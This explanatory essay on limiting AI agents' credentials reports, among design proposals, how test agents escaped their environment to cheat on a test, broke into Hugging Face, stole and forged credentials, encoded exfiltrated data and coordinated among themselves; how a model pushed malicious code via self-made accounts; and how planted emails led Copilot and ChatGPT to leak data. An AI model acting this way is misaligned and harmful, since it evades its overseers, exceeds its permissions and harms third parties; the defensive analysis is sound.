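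Hartman proposes splitting the broker in two. One part decides whether to allow a request and never handles credentials. The other handles credentials but acts only on signed decisions from the first, fetching each secret when it needs it and erasing it from memory after use. This is better than keeping every key in one process, although an intruder in the second part could still capture each secret as it passes through. Hartman also suggests storing fake credentials among the real ones, so that any attempt to use a fake raises an alarm. A company can limit the loss further by running separate brokers for its most sensitive systems and by moving services to workload identity where they support it, which leaves fewer keys to steal.

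## Deciding how much access a task gets

Someone has to choose the limits that a token issuer or broker enforces, such as the 500 courier lookups for Dana's task. To apply least privilege, this person has to know in advance what the job requires, but an agent often finds out only as it works. An invoice may refer to a credit note in another system, or a missing order may turn out to be in an archive.

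In a GitHub example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. If the user has connected it with a broad token of the older type, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A token that can only read that one repository would suit this task, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

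A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in Google's and Microsoft's systems. For some requests, Google accepts any one of several scopes and leaves the choice to the developer. Suppose an agent needs a colleague's phone number, which is in both the staff directory and the user's contacts. Permission to read either is enough, and neither permission includes the other, so someone has to judge which is less risky.

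### What each mistake costs

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at several levels of restriction. The strictest level allowed only listed network destinations, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. At that level, every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose 167.3%. Most of the additional failures came from agents running out of time or delivering a wrong solution, rather than giving up early.

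Seven of the 89 tasks required something the strictest policy forbade, which could explain up to 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss. The other 82 were still possible. The researchers restricted the machine rather than the agents' credentials, but agents probably respond to missing permissions in much the same way.

Excessive access can expose private data. In a reported attack on the GitHub setup described above, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to that public repository would have prevented this. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, notes that policy owners may still grant too much access to avoid support tickets.

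### The intersection rule

An agent's effective access should be the intersection of three sets: what the agent may do (A), what the person it serves may do (P) and what the task allows (T).

Effective access = A ∩ P ∩ T

A request succeeds only if all three permit it. Suppose the sets for Dana's task contain four permissions each:

| Permission | Agent | Dana | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
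| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read supplier contracts | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Email suppliers | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

When an agent works on a task for a user, Dana, it gets only the permissions that are in all three of the agent's set, Dana's set and the task's set. The agent can read contracts because it also works for the legal department. Without this rule, Dana could use it as a confused deputy to read contracts that the company keeps from her. The task's set stops the agent from following a planted instruction to change an invoice, even though Dana and the agent are both normally allowed to change invoices. The rule can only remove access, so if the task requires the contracts, someone with the authority has to change one of the sets.

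In an interview with Help Net Security, Thakker of KloudStax gave the rule that an agent working for one person can do only what both the agent and that person are permitted to do. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so its access depends only on its own permissions and the task.

An agent that serves several people at once is harder to limit. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not, an answer the agent prepared for Alice could reveal them to Bob. The agent could use only the access that Alice and Bob share, but it would then be less useful to Alice. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution.

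AWS applies part of the rule through session policies. When a program requests temporary credentials for a role, it can attach a session policy that lists the permissions for that session. The credentials permit only what both the role and the session policy allow, apart from any access that a resource's own policy grants directly to the session. If the role can read and change every stored file but the session policy allows only reading the 2025 invoices, the agent can do only that.

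AWS doesn't include Dana's permissions in this calculation, so whatever writes the session policy has to leave out anything she isn't allowed to do. The agent also shouldn't be able to request the role's credentials itself, because session policies are optional and it could omit the policy to get everything the role permits.

### Why OAuth scopes are too coarse

Suppose Dana wants the agent to email its finished report to her manager. An OAuth scope for sending email typically lets a program send any message to anyone from her account. The task requires only one message to one person, but the mail service has no information about the task, so it would also let the agent email the invoices to a stranger.

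*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a scope covers a type of action, such as transferring money, but not a particular action, such as transferring $100 to Bob. They argue that more detailed scopes won't solve this, because the number of combinations of recipients and amounts is enormous and some values are unknown in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of one account's balance from another account, nobody can write the amount into a scope beforehand.

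An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program include specific values in its request for permission. Sharma and colleagues object that every call would then need its own authorization. That is a serious burden in a task with dozens of calls, but the extension would work well for Dana's one email.

Scopes for reading data can also be too broad. *OAuthHub* (2026) looked at how 11 applications use Google's scopes and concluded that the scopes are not detailed enough, so applications have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. An agent that needs one message may therefore get permission to read the whole mailbox.

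### Ways to set a task's limits

A company can write one fixed profile for each kind of task and reuse it for every run. In Silverlock's example, a nightly reconciliation is allowed to collect one report, read two ledgers and post a summary to one channel. The agent cannot expand the profile during a run. Afterwards, a reviewer can look for permissions that no run has used and for refusals that coincide with failed work. Silverlock warns against changing profiles automatically, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

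Tests can also show which permissions a profile doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time from the rules that coding agents read, then runs the task again. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. This works only for tasks that someone can repeat and check.

For less predictable work, software can derive permissions from the task description or the agent's plan, but it should do this before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. *Progent* (2025) also updates its policy as the agent learns more, which makes the limits more accurate but gives an attacker a chance to influence them.

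An agent can also start with little access and request more. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the owner sets the most an agent may ever request. Each extension expires and uses up part of a budget, and powerful permissions use up more of it. The agent can never combine certain permissions, such as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. It can't get around this rule by giving up one permission before requesting another, because it may remember what it read. The researchers have not tested the proposal, and an agent has no natural reason to save its budget.

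Limits on the recipient, amount or record can make any of these methods safer. Dana's broker could allow one message, to her manager's address, with only the finished report attached. Silverlock is stricter with the nightly summary. The agent submits the identifier of a stored result, and separate software posts that result to a fixed channel in a format with no free text. For routine tasks, a fixed profile with limits like these is probably best, because nobody has to judge the agent's needs while it is running.

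### How well software chooses permissions

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested permission selection on 600 invented office tasks, each labeled with which of fifteen permissions it needed. A small language model trained on 500 of the tasks chose permissions for the other 100. It granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of them and withheld at least one necessary permission in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%.

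Before the experiment, the paper set two requirements for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could get too little access, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both. Stricter settings made the small model more precise but left up to 27% of tasks without necessary access. Using a fixed allowlist instead of the model for decisions about external email was the only change that improved both measures. It reduced the share of tasks with too little access from 21% to 18%.

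Models also grant both too little and too much access in coding tasks. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) asked models to decide which files an agent should be able to read, write or run in 120 tasks. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions the work needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making such a model more generous or more cautious would reduce one error but increase the other.

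Sharma and colleagues got much better results by checking each call against the task. In their system, every service uses a language model to work out which calls the user's request implies. Services sign the values they return, so the agent can't invent a balance to justify a payment. The system allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed an amount, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. But it assumes the request is unambiguous and every service takes part. *Progent* needs less cooperation from services, and it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% while agents remained about as useful.

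The agent's choices also matter when it has several tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, ran the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier. Each scenario offered three tools with limited access and three with more. Any of the six could do the job, though the limited ones sometimes failed temporarily. GPT-5.2 started with a more powerful tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single limited tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent likewise turned to a more powerful credential after a failure.

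In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) tried to train a small model out of this habit. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excessive access rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share with excessive access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These results come from the best of three training runs. On Yang and colleagues' scenarios, the trained model did about the same as the original (45.0% against 45.2%). Further training on similar tasks brought the figure down to 38.05%. Such training is useful, but an operator can't rely on it in place of limits.

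### When a person has to approve

Thakker would require a coding agent to stop and ask before any action that changes shared systems or data, such as a deployment or a deletion. He also separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, so the agent can do all the preparation without affecting anything. Silverlock requires approval only for changes to a task profile and for high-risk actions the profile already includes. In his design, an approval can't extend the profile during a task.

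The approver needs to see what will happen, including the recipient, the amount or the records affected, and whether anyone can undo it. Many prompts show only a command. Someone who approves running a setup script, for example, also approves whatever code is inside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed too little information.

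Some evidence now supports NIST's warning that people start to approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test, described by Hyrax, in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

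Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, which the company gives as a reason to use it by default. But Tu and Tu cite an outside test in which the classifier missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have blocked, so it isn't a reliable substitute for limits either. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. People therefore seem to read a plan more carefully than a single prompt, which supports asking Dana for one approval at the start.

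Even careful approval doesn't limit an agent if the agent can then do something that wasn't approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the product carried out an action that the approval didn't cover, such as a command with arguments that the approval prompt had hidden. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is in other products. To prevent such mismatches, Silverlock has software freeze the complete request before checking it, then execute exactly that request. An approver should see the same frozen version.

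### Passing access to sub-agents

An agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its work. Access should then narrow at every step:

1. Dana can read and change all invoices. She lets the invoice agent read last year's.
2. The agent starts a sub-agent to check one supplier and lets it read only that supplier's invoices from last year.
3. The sub-agent uses a tool that reads scanned documents and gives it access to a single invoice.

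Each step gets only the access that the previous step had and that its own job needs. For example, if a tool can access only one scanned invoice and text in that invoice misleads it, the tool can reveal only that invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that the person who started the task should be able to trace and contest every action that follows.

The token issuer can enforce this by refusing any request for more access than the parent has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes a design that uses Macaroons, which are tokens that let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. An agent can therefore narrow its own token before passing it on, without contacting the issuer.

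If Dana cancels the task, every step below her should lose the access it got through her. A sub-agent that also works on another employee's task should keep only the access that comes from that employee. The survey describes a system that tracks these links and keeps access in place as long as one independent path to it remains valid.

An agent could also use sub-agents to get around rules about combining access, as in the earlier example of two agents that could leak customer records only together. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* prevents this by having sub-agents inherit the record of what the task has already accessed.

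### Copying and restoring agents

Copying an agent can multiply its access. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units. If two copies each receive the original's permissions, together they can spend 200 while each stays within its limit. Workload identity doesn't prevent this by itself, because identical copies on the same platform can get the same name. Zhu and Wang propose dividing the remaining budget among the copies and deactivating the original in the same step.

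Restoring an agent from a backup can bring back permissions revoked since the backup was made, or a budget the agent has already spent. The restored agent should therefore get a new identity and a new decision about its access, even if its code hasn't changed. The record of spending and revocations has to be kept outside the agent, because a restore also rolls back anything stored inside it. Zhu and Wang's prototype made the intended decision in all 32 of their test cases, in two setups. They wrote the cases themselves, so this shows that the rules are workable but not that the cases cover everything that can go wrong.

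### Temporary credentials and permanent effects

A token's expiry doesn't undo what an agent has already done with it. Emails stay sent, and accounts the agent created keep working. It therefore matters whether the agent still has permission when an action becomes permanent. For example, an agent may read an approval, spend several minutes preparing a change, and then make the change after the owner has withdrawn the approval.

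Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization to close this gap. The service checks for a current approval of the exact change and makes the change in one indivisible step. If the service checked first and wrote a moment later, the owner could withdraw the approval in between. All the evidence must also come from one approval. For example, a valid approval for version 7 of a support ticket and a withdrawn approval for version 8 don't together permit a change to version 8.

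He tested how agents behave without this check, using five models and 18 tasks. The instructions said to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change:

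| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, so most of their unauthorized changes came from not knowing about the withdrawal. The status tool helped GPT because GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs, while the others often didn't check. But an agent that checks still can't know about a withdrawal that happens a second after it checks.

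The services made no unauthorized changes with commit-time authorization, but the design guaranteed this because they applied the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to judge the results. A second test better shows how the check affects the agents' work. GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and tried to publish the fixes to the live system after the owner had silently withdrawn approval for it. All 12 attempts succeeded without the check, and none succeeded with it. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent instead published to a test system, which had its own approval and which the instructions named as the alternative.

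When one service holds the approvals and another makes the changes, the approval service can issue a reservation that permits one exact change, once. The reservation can still be used after an approval is withdrawn, until it expires, so its lifetime should be very short. Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond on average to the whole process, compared with a simpler check of the same approvals.

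The check covers only changes that pass through it, and it considers only facts that somebody has configured the service to use. Within those limits, it is stricter than checking a token's scope. Under such a rule, Railway would have refused the PocketOS deletion even though the token permitted it, because nobody had approved deleting that volume.

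## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Hundreds of the agents being tested left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Hugging Face's technical timeline of July 27, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems, according to the security company SecureLayer7.

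The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to cheat on the test, which included many tasks that were probably impossible. No person told them to attack. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the solutions, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' work. They estimate that 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents shared what they found on an improvised message board, so a credential that one agent found was soon available to the rest, and anyone calculating their reach would have to treat them as a single agent.

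The incident is a rough natural test of credential starvation because, within a few days, the same group of agents tried some credentials that gave access to almost everything and others that gave access to very little.

### Credentials that were already public

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The agent checked that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens on the message board. Agents then used some of the tokens to begin the attack. In May, agents doing unrelated research for OpenAI had found six other exposed tokens and used them to create pages on Hugging Face.

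Hugging Face could have revoked the 14 tokens earlier, since it had issued them and was hosting the dataset that exposed them. But this might only have delayed the attack, because Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were also trying to create their own accounts that day.

The agents also accessed four accounts on four other services, using credentials that were already publicly exposed. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said the agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found a few more such accounts that its models had accessed during other tests.

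The technical report describes the most notable case, at a service it calls Organization 1. On July 9, the agents found a user's credentials in a public archive of pasted text. Within 45 minutes they were uploading files to the user's account, and they kept using it until July 13. The service was not at fault, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have removed the credentials by cleaning up its own systems. Only the account's owner or the service could have revoked them.

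### The credentials that widened the intrusion

Inside Hugging Face, the agents began with the workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets. One worker's environment variables contained cloud keys and a static password for an internal database. The agents first read these variables at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which quotes Hugging Face's timeline, reports that they used the password at 19:59 the same day. The password still worked more than fifteen hours after they first read it because it had no expiry. It gave them access to a database behind the dataset service, where Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed anything or copied data in bulk.

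The agents also collected temporary credentials that the cloud provider issues to each machine. These let them pose as a machine in a cluster, which is a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. They then had the cluster issue them tokens belonging to a storage program that had much more access.

They used those tokens and their full control of one machine to read a store that held 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote, "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." The store was weak because a single permission covered all of it. Some of the keys were probably harmless by themselves, but anyone who could read one could read them all.

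One of the 136 was a key for joining Hugging Face's private network. It could be reused on any device, and the agents used it for 181 enrollments. Each enrolled machine got the access of an automated build system, so it could connect to parts of the network that outsiders can't normally reach. This helped the agents download four private code repositories. The network rules around those repositories were sound, but they could not keep out a machine that had joined with a valid key.

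Another of the keys belonged to a broker that managed access to the clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker one credential for all of them, with full administrative rights. Within one second of using it, the agents were administrators of two clusters. The credential gave the same access to every cluster set up this way, and according to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents reached most of them. OpenAI's summary of the damage lists only administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged program that the agents started in another. Under either account, a separate and limited credential for each cluster would have contained the theft much better. Hugging Face admits that it had "wrongly provisioned" the broker.

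The agents also stole the key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let them create valid tokens of their own.

Delinea, following Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents used their forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's later report contradicts this. On July 12, an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, which suggests that the agents were still looking for help with their own test. The key used to forge the token could presumably have given them access to many other users' private files.

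Delinea considers the temporary machine credentials the best place to have stopped this attack. If Hugging Face had prevented ordinary programs from requesting them, control of one worker would not have led so easily to control of a cluster. This change takes little effort and is worth making anywhere, but it might not have been enough here. OpenAI describes an agent using a worker's own token to read the broker's credential. If that token didn't depend on the machine's credentials, the change would have left the agents a second route.

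### Why short lifetimes gave little protection

Several of the credentials were already temporary. The machine credentials expired automatically, and the storage program's tokens lasted 24 hours. Neither limit slowed the agents much. They went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access to several clusters in under 13 hours, which is less than the full lifetime of a storage token.

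Shorter credential lifetimes alone would not have solved this, because the agents could get replacements. They eventually ran code on 41 workers, and each time their software started on another worker, it collected that machine's current credentials and sent them back. The agents could also return to the cluster for another storage token.

Token expiry gives no protection against an attacker who has the signing key, because the attacker can make new tokens. In a second theft, on July 13, agents stole the signing key of a software package server inside OpenAI and used it to make themselves administrators. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material that the first group had left behind, along with code for forging tokens. They created a new administrator token, and the server accepted it. This would have worked even if every token forged on July 13 had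 already expired. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to leave hidden software on the server, since they could create new credentials whenever they wanted.

That access led the agents to other credentials, and on July 19 they read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face but followed the same pattern.

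Short credential lifetimes would have helped in the first hours, when the agents could read a worker's environment variables but could not yet run commands there. The agents posted the first stolen Hugging Face credentials on the message board 26 minutes after reading them. If those credentials had lasted fifteen minutes, they would have expired before other agents could use them. The agents would have had to read the variables again for each new use, which is slower and easier to notice. This advantage would have mostly disappeared once the agents controlled workers directly.

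### What held

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Delinea counts only 271 in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems, about 1.5% of the total, so a small number of successes did most of the damage. The table lists the main attempts that failed or fell short, from Delinea's account and OpenAI's report:

| What the agents tried | Result | What stopped them |
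|---|---|---|
| Changing cloud resources | The cloud refused every request | The permissions of the machine's cloud role |
| 84 operations on the credential store and cluster keys | Refused | Permissions |
| Listing the wider cluster and reading its secrets with one machine's temporary credentials | Refused | The permissions of the machine's identity |
| Connecting to the main production database | Timed out twice | A private connection and a list of approved addresses |
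| Spreading through the software build pipeline | No change reached a release | Rules on what the pipeline may run |

Every destructive call to the cloud was a dry run, a request to simulate an action without carrying it out. The refusals show that the role lacked permission, so the cloud would presumably have refused real requests too. They are still limited evidence, because the agents were only finding out what they could do and did not go on to look for a way around these particular limits. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

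The third row concerns a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Other agents started with the same kind of credential, got the cluster to issue them stronger tokens, and then read the secrets that this agent could not. The limit on the machine's identity therefore blocked direct requests for the secrets, but not this indirect route.

It is also unclear whether credential limits protected the production database. OpenAI reports that the agents had stolen production database credentials by July 12. If any of these were for the main database, only the network rules kept the agents out. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI wrote that its models had taken test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. This conflicts with Hugging Face's account, in which the agents never reached the main database and opened only the smaller one behind the dataset service.

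The rules on the build pipeline were only partly effective. OpenAI's report describes an agent that changed a private repository and got the pipeline to run code that contacted an outside address. No altered software reached users.

Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and no other customer content. The agents also read some operational records of searches. The loss was small given that they had administrative access to several clusters.

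### The clean-up

Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

According to Delinea, Hugging Face took the precaution of replacing all the tokens and credentials that its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered. It also erased and rebuilt a core cluster. Delinea argues that this was the right response because nobody can prove where a permanent, shared credential was not used. The broker's credential worked on many clusters, so evidence that the agents had entered a few of them did not show that they had stayed out of the rest.

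It was also hard to establish what the agents had taken because they had encoded much of the data they sent out. Hugging Face's first automated search of the captured traffic found few secrets. After its staff worked out the encoding, they found about four times as many. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which helped the companies realize that they were investigating the same incident.

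Hugging Face then made several lasting changes. It blocked programs in its clusters from requesting the machines' cloud credentials and moved more of those programs to workload identity. It shut down the broker and is rebuilding it. It also promised tighter rules on where requests may come from, and tools to flag tokens used from unexpected places. These promised measures fit the incident, because the agents used the machine credentials from two outside hosting companies and nothing checked whether the requests came from the machines the credentials belonged to. Binding tokens to keys would also have helped against this outside use, but not against agents running on the machines themselves.

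OpenAI made its main change to credentials before the attack. Many of its research programs had shared one credential for the package server, and in late June agents had used it to become administrators. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 20, it deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Expiring tokens would not have removed those accounts. OpenAI later removed the package server from the research environment.

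The plan in OpenAI's August report consists mostly of isolation, monitoring and training. It includes decoys that raise an alarm and closer monitoring of identity systems, but it does not commit to a limit on how long credentials last. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is training models to stay within their original permissions even when they find exposed credentials. This approach still depends on the model complying with those limits.

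### Scope, motive and detection

Delinea concludes that limited access contained the damage and detection ended the intrusion. This is the most natural reading of the incident, and I think it is broadly plausible, but both the containment and the end of the intrusion have competing explanations.

The agents were looking for material about a test, which may explain Hugging Face's small losses as much as the limits on what they could do. An intruder trying to destroy data or collect customers' files could have done far more harm with the same administrative access and signing key. The five datasets are therefore a poor measure of how well the limits worked.

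Hugging Face detected the attack later than it should have because its monitoring correctly connected the signs of an attack but did not rate them as serious enough to alert the staff on call. The team later identified how the agents were getting in and cut off their access. By then the attack was already shrinking. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* fall from 7,677 actions on July 11 to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on July 13. According to Wijk and colleagues, much of this decline occurred because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. The agents had also found little that helped them with scoring. Hugging Face's response probably ended what remained of the attack, but stopping it might have been much harder if the runs had been longer.

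There is no comparison case in which Hugging Face had narrower credentials. The best substitute is to compare credentials within the incident, and this favors narrow scope, since the agents got much further with the broker's credential than with the machine's cloud role. However, the agents could choose where to spend their effort, and when one request failed they usually had others to try, so nobody knows how long the limited credentials would have stopped them if there had been no easier ones.

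Much of the identity analysis also comes from companies that sell related products. Delinea, which sells a credential store and a broker, matches each of its four main recommendations to its own products. It says ten of the attack's twelve steps were reads of credentials or other data, but its own diagram labels only four that way. The others include running code on a worker, which no credential policy would have prevented. Delinea's facts about the refusals come from Hugging Face's timeline, and no outside investigator has published a check of them. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that their investigation would not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or the extent of the break-in.

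Sources with less to gain reach similar conclusions about credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that once the agents could run code, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials. It recommends least privilege, short lifetimes and monitoring for machine identities. OpenAI also lists least privilege among the basic protections that still matter, but warns against relying on any single control. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

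The events on OpenAI's own package server are closer to a before-and-after test. Until July 5, the agents had the shared credential and had used it to gain administrator access. OpenAI then removed the credential and blocked the route they had used. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, because the server still answered some requests that carried no credential. On July 9 it issued them anonymous tokens valid for a year. They tried and failed to turn these into administrator access, which they did not regain until they stole the signing key on July 13. The changes seem to have delayed them by several days. OpenAI made both changes at about the same time, so it's impossible to say how much of the delay each caused.

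## Harm that withholding credentials does not prevent

Withholding credentials doesn't keep an agent from using services that answer requests without them, as OpenAI's package server did. An agent can also do harm with the access its task requires, or by producing code or advice that someone with more access then uses.

### Permitted actions that combine into a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak those files by sending the employee an email, a flaw it named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions and put confidential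 details into a request that reached the outsider.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no attack that had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The outsider did not steal any credentials. Copilot was a confused deputy that read only what the employee could read, and the data left through a Microsoft address that Copilot's security rules allowed. Okta concludes that every action was authorized and that only the combination did harm. This is mostly right, but Copilot had no permission to send email, and Microsoft had tried to remove outside links from Copilot's answers. Someone listing Copilot's permissions would probably not have counted the Microsoft address as a way to send data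 out.

Shorter-lived credentials would not have prevented the leak, because it happened while the employee was using Copilot. Limiting Copilot to one project's files would have limited the leak to those files, but they might have been the ones the outsider wanted. Narrower credentials prevent this kind of leak only if they separate reading from sending, for example by assigning them to different agents that can't pass information to each other.

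Separation also makes an assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes apparently include an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, and acknowledge that Copilot might then miss relevant information. They also suggest labeling outside text so that the model doesn't treat it as instructions, and tightening the list of addresses that may receive data. The list is more reliable because it works even if the model ignores the labels.

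A later attack called ShadowLeak is harder to prevent by separation. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web, when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained data from them. The researchers reported that this worked every time in their controlled tests. Read-only access to Gmail would not have stopped the attack, since the agent only read the mail, and any visit to a website can send data out. An operator could let the agent finish browsing and then cut its web access before it opens the mail, but some research requires switching between the two.

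Okta ran 10,000 simulated attacks to test the usual restrictions, such as read-only access, blocked outbound traffic and mandatory human approval. It reports that agents with broad access could do real work but were vulnerable to injected instructions, while agents that attackers could not exploit were little more than single-purpose applications. Okta sells authorization software, and its article doesn't explain how the simulations worked or how it measured usefulness, so the results are weak evidence of how large this trade-off is. Its reasoning is plausible, though. A stolen sales password normally doesn't open the payroll system, but an agent connected to both can move data between them.

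Okta's solution is to authorize each action in context. In its example, an agent may use the sales and payroll systems in one workflow, but may not send customer data to an outside address if the instruction came from an email attachment. A rule like this could have stopped EchoLeak. But the rule is also a restriction on outbound data, so Okta's contrast between restrictions and authorization is weaker than it seems. Enforcing the rule also requires knowing where an instruction came from, which an ordinary token doesn't record and a misled agent can't be trusted to report. Okta's *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security* warns that an agent can do significant damage within its permitted scope by combining actions.

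### Access that needs no issued credential

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

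The agents needed no credential from AISI for these actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created its own accounts on GitHub, where anyone can register, and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. One agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had made, and later agents followed them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Anthropic examined eight other runs and found that in six of them Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the test computer's password. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

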